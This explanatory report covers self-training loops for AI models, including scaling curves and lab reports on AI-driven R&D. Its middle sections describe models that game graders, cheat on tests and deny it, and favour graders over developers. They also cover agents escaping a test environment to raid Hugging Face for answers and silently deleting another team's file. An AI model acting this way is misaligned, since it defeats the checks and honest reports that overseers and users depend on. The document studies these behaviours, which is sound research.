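Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on the previous one's responses. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

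Most traits stayed level or faded, including in runs of 20 cycles. When the models trained on free-form documents, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials. It was also fragile, and in one setting the optimistic trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but nearly disappeared with 26. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

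The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. Roe and colleagues paired the latest model's responses with the original model's and always marked the latest model's as preferred. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the latest model, but mostly stopped growing when each cycle restarted from the original. Training that always favours the same direction of change can therefore amplify traits over repeated cycles, which plain imitation rarely does.

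*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a fondness for owls through ten generations of models. The first model learned it from text about owls, and later ones trained only on numbers. The share of responses expressing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. A measure of the models' internal activity declined more slowly, so testing only the responses would have understated how much of the trait remained.

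Both experiments measured traits instead of skill, so they don't directly show where a reasoning loop would level off. They do support the idea that a loop needs selection to improve. They also bear on Christiano's hope that an aligned model could stay aligned through many rounds, because imitation alone seldom strengthened an unwanted trait, but repeated training towards a preference could strengthen one.

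### Passing the grade without doing the work

The goal in Go is to win, and the result under the rules was correct even when KataGo lost in elementary ways. In most other work, a grade is only a proxy for the goal, so training can teach a model to get high grades without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected test results into a program, train on test data, or play down problems with their work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers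 to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes one case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

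| Model | Average share of runs with cheating, over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range suggests that training a capable model need not make it cheat often. But a model with a low cheating rate may be doing the task as intended, or it may have learned which behaviour testers approve of.

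*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one test, a version of an OpenAI model received a request for a random odd number, alongside stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

Hints in a prompt are an unreliable test, because a model may not believe them. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For the first copy, the documents said that graders reward one style of programming and that the developer prefers another. For the second, they reversed these preferences. The measure is

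grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it

where the style is the one the first copy's grader rewards. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, explains why the conflict is necessary. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt its style because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

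Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Sensitivity to the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient in general.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. Such a model could do well on a safety test because it recognised that the test rewarded honesty, and behave differently once it thought nobody was grading honesty.

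As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two studies used different models and training runs, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

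### Why training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits become more common because they tend to occur in successful responses. They adapt the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track inherited traits. Its selection term is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

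where a response's weight is the factor by which training multiplies its probability. Suppose a model makes 16 equally likely attempts, of which eight are correct. Six of the correct attempts and two of the wrong ones use overconfident language. If training makes each correct attempt 10% more likely before rescaling the probabilities, overconfident language rises from 50% of attempts to 51.2%, although the reward ignores tone. Repeated updates can add up for as long as the trait and success occur together. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the changes in models trained with GRPO.

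Varied training may give reward-seeking a further advantage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose each of 1,000 training updates makes any strategy that succeeds on its task 1% more likely, relative to strategies that fail. With one task, every update reinforces both a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. With ten equally frequent tasks, each trick is reinforced by only 100 updates and becomes 2.7 times as likely, while the general habit is reinforced by all 1,000 and becomes about 21,000 times as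 likely. The habit can end up more common than any of the tricks even if it was thousands of times rarer at first.

*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more variety it needs to become dominant, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Training on varied tasks should favour general strategies, which include both trying to do each task well and aiming for whatever the grader rewards. These two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four kinds of flawed environment, including one in which models evaluated their own work, and found that models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Loops such as SPADE generate varied environments to teach broader skills, so mistakes in their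 checks could also teach models a broader habit of looking for such mistakes.

### Grading research and investigations

Developers are now extending model-graded training to tasks without a single correct answer. A common method is to give the grader a rubric, a list of qualities to score. *SciLENS* (2026) used rubrics to train an agent that searches for scientific evidence and writes a synthesis of it. Over 1,200 training steps, the agent's reward rose steeply, then levelled off near 80. Its tool calls started at about 48 per task, fell briefly, and then increased before the agent became more efficient. The rising reward shows that the agent learned to satisfy the rubric, but it would take a separate judge to establish that its syntheses were better.

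Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover unwanted behaviour, and found that its reward could rise without its audits improving. Their first reward depended on how worrying the findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted a hidden behaviour in each target model and gave a pass-or-fail reward, but the auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

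Comparing investigations worked better. A judge chose the better of two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, so the auditor was no longer trying to reach a fixed score. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no planted behaviour, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms.

In the best version, the auditor improved steadily over three passes through the training data. Its audit quality score reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. Its score for conversational realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although training did not reward realism separately. The auditor's skill carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from training instead of instructions. However, Rosu and Wang knew what each investigation in the training environment should find because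 they had planted it, and the developer of a new model has no such answer to grade against.

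## How fast the loops improve and where they level off

People who cite AlphaGo Zero as a precedent usually have its speed in mind. The number of days a loop takes is a poor basis for comparison, though, because a developer with more chips can often finish sooner. More useful measures are how much a system improves with each tenfold increase in computation and the point at which more computation stops helping.

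### Hex: 500 points for every tenfold increase

The cleanest measurements come from the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones used AlphaZero's algorithm to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million games.

Each network's playing strength followed a rough S-curve, starting at random play, rising quickly and then levelling off. Larger networks needed more computation but levelled off higher. The best rating any network achieved with a given amount of computation rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, until it reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of games. Jones points out that in a very simple game, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest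 number wins, a player with twice as many draws also wins two-thirds of the time.

Jones had wondered whether strength would suddenly jump, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key idea, but found no jumps. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't limited to Hex. Go seems to roughly fit the pattern too. AlphaGo Zero's longer run used about 12 times as much computation as the shorter one and scored about 900 points higher, or about 830 points per tenfold increase in computation, though on a less reliable scale.

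This kind of relation makes a loop look fastest at the beginning. Suppose a program gains 500 points per tenfold increase in compute and runs on a fixed set of chips. It gains 500 points between the first hour and the tenth, and another 500 by the hundredth, about four days in. The next 500 take until the thousandth hour, about six weeks in, and the 500 after that take more than a year. To keep gaining at a constant pace, the developer would have to keep multiplying the number of chips or find a better algorithm.

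Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed for any improvement over random play by four. Reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. Nobody has tested whether the factor of seven holds up to 19×19, the size of a full Go board, but if it does, perfect Hex at that size would take 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much computation as on 9×9.

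### How much search a tenfold increase in training replaces

Jones also measured the tradeoff between training and search. On the 9×9 board, a player given ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search computation.

A network that needs to examine 480 positions per move to reach a certain strength would need to examine only about 32 (480/15) after ten times as much training. Another tenfold increase would reduce that to about two. After about 190 times the original training, the network would reach the same strength without looking ahead, provided it was large enough to keep improving. If the developer used the first tenfold increase to train a network that needed twice as much computation per position, the same 15-fold saving in computation would leave enough for only 16 positions.

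Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and explains the result by noting that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A developer who expects to play only a few games may therefore do better to put compute into search, but over millions of games the extra training saves at least as much compute as it uses.

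### AlphaGo Zero's computation and a language model's

The published details of AlphaGo Zero allow a rough count of its arithmetic. The larger network has 40 blocks with two main layers each. At each of the board's 361 points, a layer combines 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring points into 256 new ones, with a multiplication and an addition for each pair. One evaluation of a position therefore takes

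361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 × 80 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

The 40-day run had 29 million games of about 200 moves, with 1,600 passes per move, so it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

| Training run (rough estimates) | Operations |
|---|---|
| Perfect Hex on a 9×9 board | 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 3 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 8 × 10²¹ |
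| DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Three months on a cluster of the size planned for 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The R1-Zero figure assumes an average of 5,000 tokens per attempt. The last row stands in for a current frontier model, because the leading developers don't publish their totals. It assumes 400,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less computation than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Most of R1-Zero's total computation had gone into training its base model, whereas AlphaGo Zero used all of its computation in the self-play loop.

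Repeating AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would take the 2026 cluster longer than the roughly 15 minutes its raw computing power implies, because each batch of games needs the network trained on earlier batches, and a single game takes over a minute at 0.4 seconds per move. Adding chips allows more games in each round, but beyond a certain point it doesn't shorten the round.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

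Reinforcement learning for language models has its own S-curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring them, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems and measured the average share of attempts that succeeded on those. The results fitted this curve:

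R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C processor-hours, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of processor-hours needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Khatri and colleagues measured B at about 2 and A at 61% for their best recipe, ScaleRL. When B is 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much computation, and another fourfold increase brings the model to 98.5%.

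The table compares two invented recipes that both start at 20% and have a B of 2. The slower one reaches half its gain after 2,000 processor-hours, and the faster one after 1,000.

| Processor-hours (invented figures) | Slower recipe, ceiling 61% | Faster recipe, ceiling 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 36.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| 4,000 | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 16,000 | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| 64,000 | 61.0% | 52.0% |

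A developer who stopped at 2,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice, and recommend estimating a run's ceiling by fitting the curve to the early part of the run. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. But the fits became stable only when they left out roughly the first 1,500 hours.

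Some changes raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it sooner. In an early version of the recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function, larger batches and longer answers also raised it. But when Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, so several of the improvements seem to solve overlapping problems.

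Model size had a larger effect. Llama-4 Scout, a much bigger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation and had a much higher ceiling. This resembles Hex, where a larger network could get past a smaller one's plateau. In Hex, however, the plateaus ended at perfect play. The 61% ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, and a better system could presumably solve many of the remaining problems.

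The study has two limits as a guide to AlphaGo-like loops. First, its main measure was performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which can differ from performance on other tasks. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the main measure was still rising. Second, each run started from a fixed model and trained it once. The study did not retrain a larger base model on the results and repeat the process, which might raise the ceiling from one generation to the next.

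### Better answers or longer ones

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was running out of cheap gains. The argument uses charts that OpenAI and xAI published for their reasoning models:

1. For o1, 100 times as much reasoning per question raised the score on a difficult mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Training with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.
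2. The second line is half as steep. To match 100 times as much reasoning, a developer would therefore need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Each of the early generations of GPT models used about 100 times as much pre-training as the last. Ord equates this with 1,000 times as much reasoning, and so with 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
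4. The early increases cost little because reinforcement learning was about 1% of the training bill. By the time of xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, it appeared to cost as much as pre-training. From there, a further tenfold increase would multiply the whole bill by 5.5.

Ord also found that the training makes a reasoning model somewhat better than its base model at the same answer length, but that in an early comparison most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer. The developer has to pay for this longer reasoning every time the model answers.

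AlphaGo Zero's raw network went from random moves to roughly the strength of AlphaGo Fan, so each round of search began from a better player. Language models would differ from Go in an important way if reinforcement learning mainly teaches them to think for longer. Distillation would then improve their quick answers only slightly, giving the next round only a slightly better starting point, and further gains would come mainly from using more compute per answer.

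The million-fold figure in the third step falls by a factor of about 20 under one reasonable change of assumption. Ord cites Jones's Hex experiments for the exchange rate between training and reasoning, along with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. But Jones's factor of 15 for each tenfold increase gives 15², or 225, for a hundredfold increase, not 1,000. Doubling the number of powers of ten squares this factor, giving about 50,000 instead of 1,000,000. That is still a very large increase, and results from a board game may not apply to language models.

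A critic could also object that the lines describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and that developers had strong reasons to look for better ones. Khatri and colleagues showed that there was much room for improvement, since a change in numerical precision could raise a performance ceiling by nine points. Their curves are also far steeper in the middle than Ord's lines. The two probably differ because performance under a single recipe climbs quickly and levels off, then climbs again when developers change the model, the problems or the method. Several such climbs joined together would look like the long, shallow line in OpenAI's charts.

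In the same study, the model improved a great deal in standard runs that limited its reasoning to 12,288 tokens, although its answers may have grown longer within that limit. Raising the limit on a whole answer from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit Ord's emphasis on longer reasoning. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof, and one of h1's successful runs in Lean took 95 hours. But h1 with a cheap model matched AlphaProof's tree search on research conjectures for under 30 cents a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability comes only from spending more per problem. Smaller networks and better chips can also lower prices, so the low price doesn't show how much training contributed. A direct test would give successive models the same number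 of tokens per question and compare their scores with the amount of reinforcement learning each had received. No developer appears to have published both the scores and the training amounts for the leading models of 2026.

### What sets the length of a round

The pace of a loop also depends on how long each round takes. A round has to generate attempts, check them and update the model. If these happen one after another, then

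time per round = longest attempt + time to check it + time to train

A language model generates attempts slowly because it writes one token at a time, and adding chips doesn't allow later parts of an answer to be generated before earlier ones. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an answer of 8,800 tokens takes about three minutes and one of 32,000 takes about eleven. Suppose 16 attempts start together, each on its own share of the hardware, and 15 take three minutes while the other takes eleven. By the time the last one finishes, the hardware has been busy for 56 of the 176 available minutes, or 32% of the time.

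Even busy chips do relatively little arithmetic when generating text, because they must fetch the network's parameters from memory again for each new token. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's training took 3.75% as many processor-hours as pre-training its base model. The training used only about 0.25% as many operations, by the estimates above.

Developers reduce the waiting by generating answers and training the model at the same time. In the arrangement that worked best for Khatri and colleagues, some processors generate answers continuously while others train the model. Those generating answers switch to the updated model as soon as it is ready, even partway through an answer. The drawback is that some training data comes from a slightly outdated model. They let training run up to eight updates ahead of answer generation, which worked better than the other limits they tried. They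 also cut off very long reasoning and made the model give its answer. Overlapping the two steps helped the model reach its performance ceiling sooner but barely changed that ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues found that, with the total number of attempts fixed, it made little difference whether the model tried each problem 8, 16, 24 or 32 times, though they thought this might change with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to use computation for sampling.

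Checking a number against a known answer takes almost no time, so it hardly affects a study like this one. Checking software can take longer than writing it. Running checks in parallel lets a developer handle more attempts, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first result. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 200 batches of games. The table shows how long 200 rounds would take at other speeds if each had to finish before the next began.

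| Time for one round | Example | Time for 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | R1-Zero's batches of mathematics and code | 2.5 days |
| 22 minutes | AlphaGo Zero's batches of games | 3 days |
| 1 day | a long programming task | 200 days |
| 3 months | a laboratory experiment | 50 years |

Another loop could need fewer than 200 rounds if its model learned more from each result, and overlapping long tasks also saves time. But a loop that learns from three-month experiments can't match AlphaGo Zero's pace by adding computers, unless a fast simulation can replace most of the experiments.

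The supply of tasks also limits the loop. An and colleagues (2025) had observed in *Polaris* that once a problem becomes easy for a model, it usually stays easy. Khatri and colleagues tested a version of their method that permanently drops any problem the model solves in at least 90% of its attempts. This raised the ceiling because the model no longer trained on problems it could learn nothing from, but it also meant that the stock of useful problems could only shrink. The longest run had 7,400 training steps, which would be about seven passes through the collection at the study's standard 48 problems per step, though this run used larger batches. The curve explicitly describes a fixed model and fixed training data. Systems such as SPADE are meant to get around the fixed-data limit by writing new tasks, but no comparable curve shows whether the ceiling then keeps rising.

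### What the laboratories report about their own pace

If successive models were speeding up the work on their successors, the effect might show in the overall progress of the companies that build them. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and investment.

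Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had a different emphasis. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computation used to develop the next Gemini models.

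Both statements can be true. If AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive while each new advance becomes 1.5 times as hard, progress continues at the old rate, but it would have slowed without AI. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview, or they may use different standards for what counts as significant.

We can't infer much about amplification and distillation from either statement. An AI agent that fixes bugs, schedules experiments or tunes a training run contributes to self-improvement in Kavukcuoglu's sense, even if no model learns from another's reasoning. A distillation loop could also be working well inside a company whose overall progress looked steady, because slower work elsewhere could hide the loop's gains. To measure the loop, DeepMind would have to publish how much each generation gained from training on the last one's output, with model size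 and computation held constant.

Anthropic's record suggests a faster pace. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

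This counts against Ord's forecast of less progress from additional computation, which was published in the month the faster period began. It counts less against the claim about reinforcement learning itself, because larger base models, better methods or longer reasoning could have produced the gains. The public evidence can't separate these causes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.
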